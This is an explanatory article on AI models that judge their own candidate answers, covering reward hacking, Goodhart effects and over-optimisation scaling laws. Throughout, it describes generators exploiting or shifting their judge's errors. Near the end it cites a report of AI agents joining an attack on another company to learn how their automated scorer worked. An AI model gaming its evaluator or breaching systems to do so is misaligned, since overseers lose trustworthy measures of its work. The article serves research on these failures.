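# Foundation models as judges of their own candidate solutions, and what happens when the judge is optimised against

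## What is a self-judging loop, and in what sense does the judge become part of the environment?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chat assistants are the best-known kind. A model that can write an essay can usually grade one too, and a growing number of systems use the same model for both. The model generates candidate answers and scores them, and the system uses the scores to select answers or to determine which behaviour further training strengthens.

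This arrangement is a *self-judging loop*. The model is the *generator* when it writes and the *judge* when it scores, though the two may differ only in their instructions. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both author and judge of the same college application essays, with a different prompt for each role. Similarly, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of very large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training stage in which the network that learns to answer also grades its own attempts at tasks that no simple program can check.

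### One cycle, four forms

In a self-judging loop, the generator samples one or more candidate answers to a question. The judge evaluates them and returns a number, a verdict or a comment. The system uses that output to keep, rewrite or reinforce candidates, and usually starts again. Versions of the loop differ mainly in how much the judge's output can change in the system and how long those changes last.

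In *best-of-n* selection, the judge's scores affect only which answer is returned. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the method as drawing n candidates and returning the one with the highest score, with ties broken at random. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change, and the scores for one question have no effect on the next.

*Iterative self-refinement* feeds the judgment back to the generator as text. In the essay experiment of Pan and colleagues, the judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and added written suggestions. The generator then used this feedback to rewrite the essay, and the two repeated the process for five rounds. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a minimal version among its methods, in which the model writes a draft, then receives it back with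 an instruction to review and improve it. The model gives no numerical score and judges the draft as part of rewriting it.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used it to collect short stories about a spy and a politician. The program kept an *archive*, a table with one axis from romance to horror and another from happy to tragic endings, and stored the best story found so far in each cell. At each step it picked a stored story at random and prompted a language model to write a similar one. A language model then answered yes or no on whether the new story was good, and chose between labels such as "happy" and "tragic" to place it in the table. The probabilities of those answers served as the scores, and the program stored the new story if its cell was empty or held a worse one. This method is closely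 related to a self-judging loop, but it used a separately tuned model for the feedback, whereas in a self-judging loop the same model writes and judges the candidates.

Training on self-given rewards changes the generator, usually in one of two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts to collect more reward. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) applied this to moral argument. Its model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. These judgments gave each argument a strength score, minus a penalty for length, and the update made the stronger arguments more probable. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers instead of a numerical reward, and raises the probability of the accepted answer relative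 to the rejected one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used this method in a loop where a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and then trained on accepted answers over rejected ones.

A bad judgment can do more harm the longer its effect lasts. A mistaken verdict in a best-of-n call spoils one answer. In a training run, the same mistake changes the weights and affects the answers to all similar questions later. In an evolutionary archive, a wrongly accepted candidate becomes a parent of future candidates.

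### Why let a model grade itself?

The most obvious reason to have a model judge its own work is cost. Programs can check a sum or test a piece of code, but for essays and advice, developers have usually collected many human ratings and trained a separate scoring model on them. *DeepSeek-V4* reports better results after replacing such scoring models with a small, varied set of human annotations, though this result is self-reported. Evolutionary search had a related difficulty. Earlier work relied on measures that someone could write as a formula, such as the height, width and mass of a simulated robot, and no such formula exists for whether a story is a romance.

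Bradley and colleagues cite evidence that a model can often evaluate a text more easily than it can produce one of the same quality. If so, the judge's feedback can improve the generator even when the two are the same network. Whether evaluation is easier depends heavily on the task.

Some designers see an advantage in using one model as both generator and judge. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains a single model to write research reports and evaluate them, on the grounds that both jobs draw on overlapping skills, such as understanding the query and handling evidence. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the generator's weights as the judge, partly to keep the judge's standard close to what the generator can do. It also rewards correct final answers separately, so the judge's score mostly distinguishes between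 lines of reasoning that the answer check scores the same.

The overlap is also a liability. Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and a judge built on the same model are vulnerable to the same shortcuts, and that the judge therefore misses flaws the author misses. An independent judge might catch those flaws even if it were worse at judging quality overall.

### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

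The judge's number is a *proxy score*, the quantity that the loop pushes up. It stands in for the *gold score*, a better measure of quality such as the ratings of careful human readers or a match with a held-out answer key. Gold scores are imperfect too, and Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent measure captures before they treat it as truth. Most self-judging loops use a *reference-free* judge, which sees the question and the candidate but no correct answer. Zhou argues that when such a judge simply scores the answer, it measures how plausible the answer looks.

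The problem with proxies long predates language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular form of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to language models.

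*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a score can become misleading when it is used to select candidates. The mildest is unavoidable. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, the top-scoring candidate was probably helped by luck, so its quality will tend to fall short of its score, though it may still be the best choice available. A worse case arises when selection reaches candidates unlike any on which the score proved reliable, because the relation between score and quality may no longer hold at all.

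A judge's errors do damage only when it scores a worse candidate above a better one and the loop can reach the worse one. An inflated score is harmless in itself. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks the candidates perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no damage.

Where answers are simply right or wrong, two quantities describe the problem. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The *judge-truth gap* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Zhou links them with a piece of bookkeeping. Write *a* for the share of correct answers, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Then

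gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × FNR.

Wrongly accepted answers widen the gap and wrongly rejected ones narrow it, so a judge can make many errors of both kinds and still have a gap of zero.

### What the optimiser can reach

Reinforcement learning theory divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which includes everything else and returns rewards. The division need not follow a physical boundary. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors. The computation of reward is always part of the environment because it defines the task. The agent may know exactly how this computation works, but cannot change it.

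In a self-judging loop, the generator produces an answer and the judge turns it into a reward. The reward does not depend on any other effect of the answer, such as whether an essay moves a reader or a bridge built from a calculation stands. The optimiser is whatever procedure raises the score, whether by selection, revision or training, and its environment therefore consists of the questions and the judge. That environment includes the judge's mistakes as well as its sound verdicts. The optimiser has no way to separate the two, because it receives only the score, and a good essay can score the same as one that benefits from a blind spot in the judge.

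A *frozen judge*, whose weights stay fixed, fits the textbook picture even if it began as an exact copy of the generator. Its errors also stay fixed, so the optimiser can only find outputs that trigger them, which is called *exploitation*.

A *shared judge* uses the same weights as the generator throughout training. The update that makes a winning essay more probable also changes the network that will judge the next one, so the agent can affect how its reward is computed. This effect is *rewriting* when it makes the judge accept more than it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes the grades is similar, because the grades change without any change in what the pupils have learned. In the other case, the generator exploits what the judge already overlooks, like a pupil who has worked out which mistakes the marker misses.

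But the teacher comparison overstates the control involved. An ordinary reinforcement learning update treats the rewards as fixed numbers and adjusts the probability of the answers that earned them. It contains no term that rewards the network for becoming a more lenient judge, so the judge changes as a side effect, and it could become stricter or merely more erratic. Some systems train the judge deliberately. DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to the judge as well, with some human annotation. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* gives its evaluator a separate reward for choosing criteria that produce stable, reproducible results, though stability alone is no evidence that the criteria are good.

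The distinction between a fixed and a moving judge is unclear in two cases. In the first, developers may notice an exploit and repair the judge, after which the generator adapts to the repaired version. Wahi calls this co-adaptation, and it can happen even when the generator and judge are separate models. In the second, the judge's standard can change even though its weights are frozen. A judge in a long refinement session reads the earlier drafts and comments along with the current essay, and may grade that essay differently from a judge that sees it alone.

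### Ten essays

Suppose a model writes ten essays on one topic. A careful reader and the judge each score every essay out of ten, and 7 or above counts as good. Essay J has little substance, but it opens with a confident thesis and ends with a moving anecdote, and the judge overrates essays with these features.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
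| Careful reader (gold) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge (proxy) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The judge is decent by most standards. Its scores are within one point of the correct score on nine of the ten essays. It accepts three essays (A, B and J), and three are actually good (A, B and C), so the judge-truth gap is zero. Its false-positive rate is one in seven.

If the system draws one essay at random, the average gold score is 5.5. If it draws two and keeps the one the judge scores higher, the average rises to 5.8. With four it falls back to 5.5, and with all ten the winner is always J, which has a gold score of 3. Meanwhile, the judge's average score for the winner rises from 5.9 to 7.0, 7.9 and finally 9. Pushing the proxy past the point where the gold score stops rising is *over-optimisation*, and here a single misjudged essay is enough to produce it.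 A rarer flaw would take more draws to find. If one output in a hundred had J's style, ten draws would include at least one such output about 10 per cent of the time, and three hundred draws would do so about 95 per cent of the time.

Training on the same verdicts uses more than the winner. Pairing each accepted essay with each rejected one gives 21 training pairs. J is the preferred example in seven of them, and in all seven the careful reader preferred the other essay. Suppose that after this round the generator writes three essays in J's style out of ten, with the two new ones replacing G and H. A frozen judge now accepts five essays, but only three are good. The gap between the share accepted and the share that are good has grown from zero to 0.2, and the false-positive rate has risen from one in seven to three in seven. The judge has not changed, but its false-positive rate depends on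 which wrong answers it is given, and the generator now produces different ones.

If the weights are shared, the judge may also shift in the same round. Suppose it now gives a 7 to any essay that used to get a 6. When it grades the *original* ten essays again, it also accepts C, D and F, making six in all, and the gap on these unchanged essays is 0.3. On the new essays the two effects combine, so the judge accepts eight, three are good, and the gap is 0.5.

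The rise in the acceptance rate from three in ten to eight in ten does not show how much came from each source. Two extra measurements help separate them. Scoring the new essays with a saved copy of the old judge isolates exploitation, and Zhou froze the starting judge for that purpose. Scoring a fixed set of old texts with the new judge shows whether the judge has changed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran that check on arguments that people had already rated and found that their judge had changed, leaving more comparisons undecided.

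## What does research on reward-model over-optimisation predict?

Most measurements of over-optimisation come from experiments in which the judge is a separate network called a *reward model*. Developers train it on pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the answer people preferred, to give any answer a single score that predicts such preferences. They then train a generator to produce answers that score well. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) and is used to train most chat assistants. The reward model is a frozen judge, and results from these experiments are the natural starting point for predicting how a self-judging loop will behave.

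### A larger model in place of human raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots the gold score against the amount of optimisation. Each point on the curve needs many ratings, which would have been very expensive to collect from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold score instead. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, served as proxies. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. The proxies were trained on 90 per cent of these labels and tested on the other 10 per cent.

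The generator, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, answered a broad range of written instructions. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to measure the result. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked and started to fall.

One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Scores for single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.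 The gold model also scored the pothole sentence higher than "A sponge", which most people would call the right answer. The experiments therefore measure how far a small model departs from a large one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

### Measuring how far the generator has moved

The horizontal axis of these plots is *KL distance*. Take an answer from the optimised generator, divide its new probability by its original probability, and take the logarithm. The average over the new generator's answers is the KL distance, in units called nats. If every answer it gave had become exactly twice as probable as before, the distance would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

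Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but it still changes which answers come out, so it has a KL distance too. Rank all possible answers by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land at any rank *u*. The best of *n* samples lands near the top, and an answer at rank *u* becomes *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as probable as it was. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

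KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The distance grows very slowly. It is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

The derivation assumes that no answer is sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long essays easily meet this condition, but when nearly all of a model's samples fall on three or four possible sums, the formula greatly overstates how far selection has moved the model.

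### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple curves when they plotted it against *d*, the square root of KL distance. With the original generator's average gold score set to zero, the curves are

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α is the real improvement per unit of distance at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as distance grows.

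The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and the score returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance, and the score returns to zero at *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

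Suppose, as an invented example, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at *d* = 2, where the KL divergence is *d*² = 4 nats. Solving log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 4 gives *n* of about 147. The gold scores below are in standard deviations above the original generator's average.

| Samples (n) | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
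| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Ten samples capture five-sixths of the possible gain, and a developer who overshoots to 1,000 loses very little. The score returns to zero only at about 24 million samples. Overshooting with best-of-n does little harm on a curve like this one, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples as the last.

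Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each update starts from the generator that the previous update produced, and in these experiments KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5 would peak at 7.4 nats with a gold score of 1.36, and further training could quickly pass that point. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL distance for the same gain. The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and later reaches a higher gold peak.

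The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning one. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin and probably fails there. They found both formulas by trying different forms until one fitted, and no comparable formula worked for the proxy score.

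*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible outcomes as selection gets stronger: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A rise followed by a fall is a recurring result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it in best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In robot control, *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger *n* increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores.

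### Four ways for a score to mislead

Gao and colleagues explain their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The *regressional* effect is the familiar, unavoidable one: the best-scoring answers tend to fall short of their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the proxy score X̂ equals the gold score X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected gold score of an answer whose proxy score is *x* is

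E[X | X̂ = *x*] = E[X] + (*x* − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If essays average 5.5 with a variance of 4, and the judge's error averages zero with a variance of 1, an essay that scores 9.5 has an expected quality of 5.5 + 4 × 0.8, or 8.7. With an error variance of 4, its expected quality is 7.5. This correction makes the forecast more accurate, but it shrinks every score's distance from the average by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

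According to this formula, the expected gold score rises whenever the proxy score does, however noisy the judge. Under these assumptions, regressional error can reduce the gains from optimisation but can't make the expected gold score fall. Since the measured gold scores did fall, some other effect must be at work.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the *extremal* effect, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the pattern learned by the proxy held. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they saw optimised generators write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They attribute most of the β term to this effect, and the amount by which α falls below the slope of the proxy score to the regressional effect.

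A *causal* effect arises when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds length without information. The causal effect would look much like the regressional effect in these plots. The *adversarial* effect requires a generator that actively manipulates the proxy, and Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do that.

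The regressional result also depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the score as the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when errors are normal. But when extreme errors are common enough that the error has a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal become negatively related among the top scorers. A higher score in that range is evidence of a worse answer, even though the error is independent of quality.

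### Bigger judges, bigger generators

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was the same for every size, while β fell as size increased. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

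The size of the generator mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, optimising both against the same small proxy. The larger one started from better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests, contrary to intuition, that a more capable generator is not necessarily better at finding a judge's mistakes.

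When a model judges its own candidate solutions, making the model larger enlarges both the generator and the judge. If the judge's errors behaved like those of a reward model, larger models would over-optimise less, because a larger judge reduces over-optimisation and a larger generator does little to increase it.

### What a KL penalty does

RLHF usually trains the generator to maximise its average proxy score minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the generator's KL distance from the original model, where λ sets the penalty's strength. It is meant to keep the generator's answers similar to those the judge was trained on.

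In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL distance, and a stronger penalty only made a run converge sooner. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, which is the judge's score, without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

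A developer who treats the penalty as a stopping rule still has to know where to stop. The gold score's peak depends on α and β, and estimating them requires gold scores. Developers can't locate the peak from the proxy score, because it is still rising when the gold score starts to fall.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can protect true quality, even in theory, depends on how rare extreme errors in the proxy score are. If the error is independent of true quality and very large errors are extremely rare (a *light tail*), relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. If very large errors are only moderately rare (a *heavy tail*), some generators achieve an enormous average proxy score at almost no KL distance from the starting generator, with no improvement in true quality.

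Suppose one output in a billion gets a proxy score above 1,000 by mistake, and the generator learns to produce such an output once in every thousand answers. Its average score rises by at least 1, while its KL divergence from the original model rises by only about 0.013 nats. The other 999 answers are the same as before, so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from rare scoring errors. If the chance of a score above 1,000 were instead *e* to the power −1,000, as it would be with an exponential tail, the same change would add about 0.99 nats, enough for the KL penalty to discourage it.

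Kwa and colleagues then used two open reward models to score thousands of random or model-written texts, and the results mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring nonsense and found only modest scores, on strings so improbable that using them in one answer out of a hundred would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, and a judge's mark out of ten is bounded. But the theory's reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that real reward models meet this condition.

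### Replacing the judge between rounds

Developers can also stop, collect new labels on the generator's current answers, train a fresh reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. Divide a total distance *d* into *k* rounds of *d*/*k* each, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. Each round then contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

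*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

Using fresh judges over *k* rounds therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. This helps most when β is large, which is when the old judge was going badly wrong, but it does not reduce the losses included in α. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, while going from three to four adds only 0.29β*d*.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a generator of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and for most designs the improvement slowed after the third. This pattern broadly agrees with the logarithm in the formula, though Wolf and colleagues did not set out to fit it. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every design they tried. Training each new reward model on all the labels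 collected so far worked much better than other ways of using them.

All of this improvement comes from the new labels that the gold model supplies in every round. A self-judging loop can also retrain its judge, but if the judge produces its own labels, this analysis gives no reason to expect a gain.

### The same hump without a reward model

Preference optimisation also over-optimises, even though it learns directly from pairs of answers and has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three variants of the method and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate served as the gold score. As the models moved further from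 their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With a loose penalty, models typically did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in *d*, which has the same shape as their best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well. The study therefore supports the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but it does not establish which formula describes this pattern.

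This method is of special interest because the judge is, in a mathematical sense, the generator. The best possible generator for a reward *r* under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(*r*/λ). Turn that relation round, and any trained generator implies a reward:

*r* = λ log(new probability / original probability), up to a constant for each question.

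Preference optimisation trains the generator so that this implied reward agrees with the labels. The reward measures how the generator's own probabilities have shifted, so it changes with every update.

The labels constrain the generator very little. Rafailov and colleagues give a toy case with three possible answers and two comparisons, one in which the first answer beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. A generator that splits its probability evenly between these two answers fits the data perfectly. So does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which no one rated, as long as the other two remain equally likely. In a small simulated task, they saw probability move onto such unrated sequences during training. They also found that the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the generator's summaries.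 This is hard to reconcile with a tentative finding by Gao and colleagues that two reward models with equal test loss are about equally robust to optimisation.

The 1-billion-parameter models began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest over-optimised much less, and hardly at all under one variant. A bigger generator here also means a bigger implied judge, and Gao and colleagues found that bigger judges withstand optimisation better, so this result need not contradict the weak effect of generator size described above.

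The preference labels in these runs existed before training and never changed, so none of the runs was a self-judging loop. The result still matters for such loops, because a model that trains on its own preferred answers in this way can get worse because its verdicts are bad or because even good verdicts leave so much undetermined. Only a control run with verdicts from an outside source would separate the two causes.

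### The 2026 re-examination

Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the amount of labelled data affects their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* the permitted KL distance, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

The argument treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *m* draws lies about σ√(2 log *m*) above the average. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about any others, so however a developer uses them, the gain can't exceed roughly what picking the best of 2*M* answers would bring. Separately, a generator within KL distance *K* of the original can gain at most σ√(2*K*). The lower of the two limits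 applies. The advice is to let the KL distance grow with log *M*, because a smaller allowance wastes labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. The peaks followed √log *M* closely. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80 per cent for √*M* and 57 per cent for *M* itself. By this formula, quality improves slowly with more labels, since a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only 40 per cent.

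The exact form is less certain than the slowness. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, too close to the square root's fit to tell the two apart, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. All the fits were looser when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference. Aouad and colleagues also used no human raters and trained no generators, instead imitating reinforcement learning by reweighting the answers already drawn.

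Their theory explains why the gold score rises and levels off better than it explains why the score then falls. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the labels, so its expected score equals the expected gold score. Optimising harder against such a judge can stop the gain but never reverse it. A decline therefore points to a judge whose scores are higher than its evidence supports.

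### When the judge is the generator

When the judge is a frozen copy of the generator, a reasonable first guess is that the qualitative pattern above still holds: the judge's score rises, real quality may peak early, and finding that peak requires a measurement independent of the judge. The numerical results don't apply, because several of their assumptions fail.

The curves describe optimisation against a fixed judge, which the generator can exploit but not change. With shared weights, every update may change the judge too, so α and β can drift during the run, and a curve fitted to the first thousand steps may not describe the next thousand. The implied reward in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues also changes with the generator, but even there, fixed human labels constrained it.

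The source of the errors is different too. A reward model in these studies errs mainly because it was trained on a limited number of labels, and its worst errors are on unusual answers, which take a lot of optimisation to reach. A self-judge may share the generator's blind spots, as Pan and colleagues suspect. Those errors would be on common answers, which the loop reaches at once. Suppose a model gets a question wrong six times in ten and, as judge, always prefers a wrong answer to a right one. A single sample is right 40 per cent of the time, the judge's pick from two samples 16 per cent, and its pick from four less than 3 per cent. Accuracy falls with each added sample, without rising first, so the best number of samples is one.

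The regressional formula fails at the same point, since it requires errors that are independent of quality. When they are not, and both are normally distributed, the factor Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) becomes

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z)),

where Cov(X, Z) is negative if the judge tends to overrate bad answers. Let the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, with a correlation of −0.6 between the two. The factor is then about −0.08, so a higher score predicts a slightly worse answer from the first step onwards. Whether real self-judges come anywhere near this is a matter for measurement.

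The rule of Aouad and colleagues has a related problem. It assumes that the original generator's choices are unrelated to quality, so everything the judge knows about quality is new information. A model judging its own answers draws on knowledge that has already shaped them. Its verdicts also don't increase *M*, the number of comparisons that carry information about the gold score, no matter how many it produces.

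Finally, the curves come from experiments in which optimisation found high-scoring mistakes without any model trying to deceive the judge. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down once models can manipulate a proxy deliberately. That possibility is no longer remote. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 summary of work by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that AI agents' most common reason for joining an attack on another company was to learn how their automated scorer worked.

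## How well can a model judge its own work before anything is optimised?

A self-judging loop starts with a model judging its ordinary answers, before selection or training has favoured any of them. Whether even one round of filtering helps depends on how good these judgments are.

### The generation-verification gap

The case for self-judging rests on the hope that language models can check answers to everyday questions more easily than they can produce them. Factoring very large numbers has this property. Nobody knows a quick way to do it, but a computer can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them.

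Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this hope into a measurable quantity. A generator answers a set of questions, a judge scores the answers, and a filter keeps those with high scores. The *generation-verification gap* is

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers.

If 60 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and 67 per cent of the answers it keeps after judging them are correct, the gap is 7 points. A larger gap is better because it means the model's selection raised accuracy more. The judge-truth gap is a different quantity, which measures how far a judge overstates accuracy.

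Song and colleagues tested about twenty open base models from 2023 and 2024, which have had no chat training. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged every answer once. The table gives the accuracy in per cent and the gap in points for each model in one family, Qwen-2.

| Model size (parameters) | School mathematics | Factual questions | Small sudoku puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 (+0.2) | 6.5 (−0.1) | 0.7 (−0.1) |
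| 1.5 billion | 48.8 (+1.3) | 13.9 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) |
| 7 billion | 76.4 (+2.4) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 2.1 (−0.1) |
| 72 billion | 81.7 (+2.5) | 41.5 (+0.3) | 8.8 (+17.0) |

The mathematics gains look small partly because the larger models had little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also divided the gain on each question by the remaining room for improvement. By this measure, the smallest model closed 0.4 per cent of its shortfall in mathematics and the largest closed 20 per cent. They report that this relative gain rises steadily with the amount of computation used in training, but their figures include exceptions. For example, when models marked answers out of ten, the 4-billion-parameter model in the Qwen-1.5 family closed 6.9 per cent of its shortfall, while the 7-billion-parameter model closed only 5.5 per cent.

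The judging prompt also affected whether filtering helped. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model reasoned before giving a verdict, filtering raised its accuracy by 1.8 points. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the filter instead kept the 20% of its answers that the model, without reasoning first, rated most likely to be correct.

### Where checking is easier

On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Song and colleagues think this is because a model that has not learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against. Their factual test used only the immediate verdicts, the less reliable method, so this result alone is weak evidence.

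Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar division with judges that reasoned before judging. Filtering helped more on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on general knowledge and science questions. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, where the obvious check is to redo the calculation.

How much a model gains from judging its own solutions depends on whether it can carry out the check, as well as on how much work the check takes. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but in experiments by Song and colleagues, only the largest models gained from judging their own grids. The researchers suspect that most models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in their training data but very little sudoku checking.

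### Slips and misconceptions

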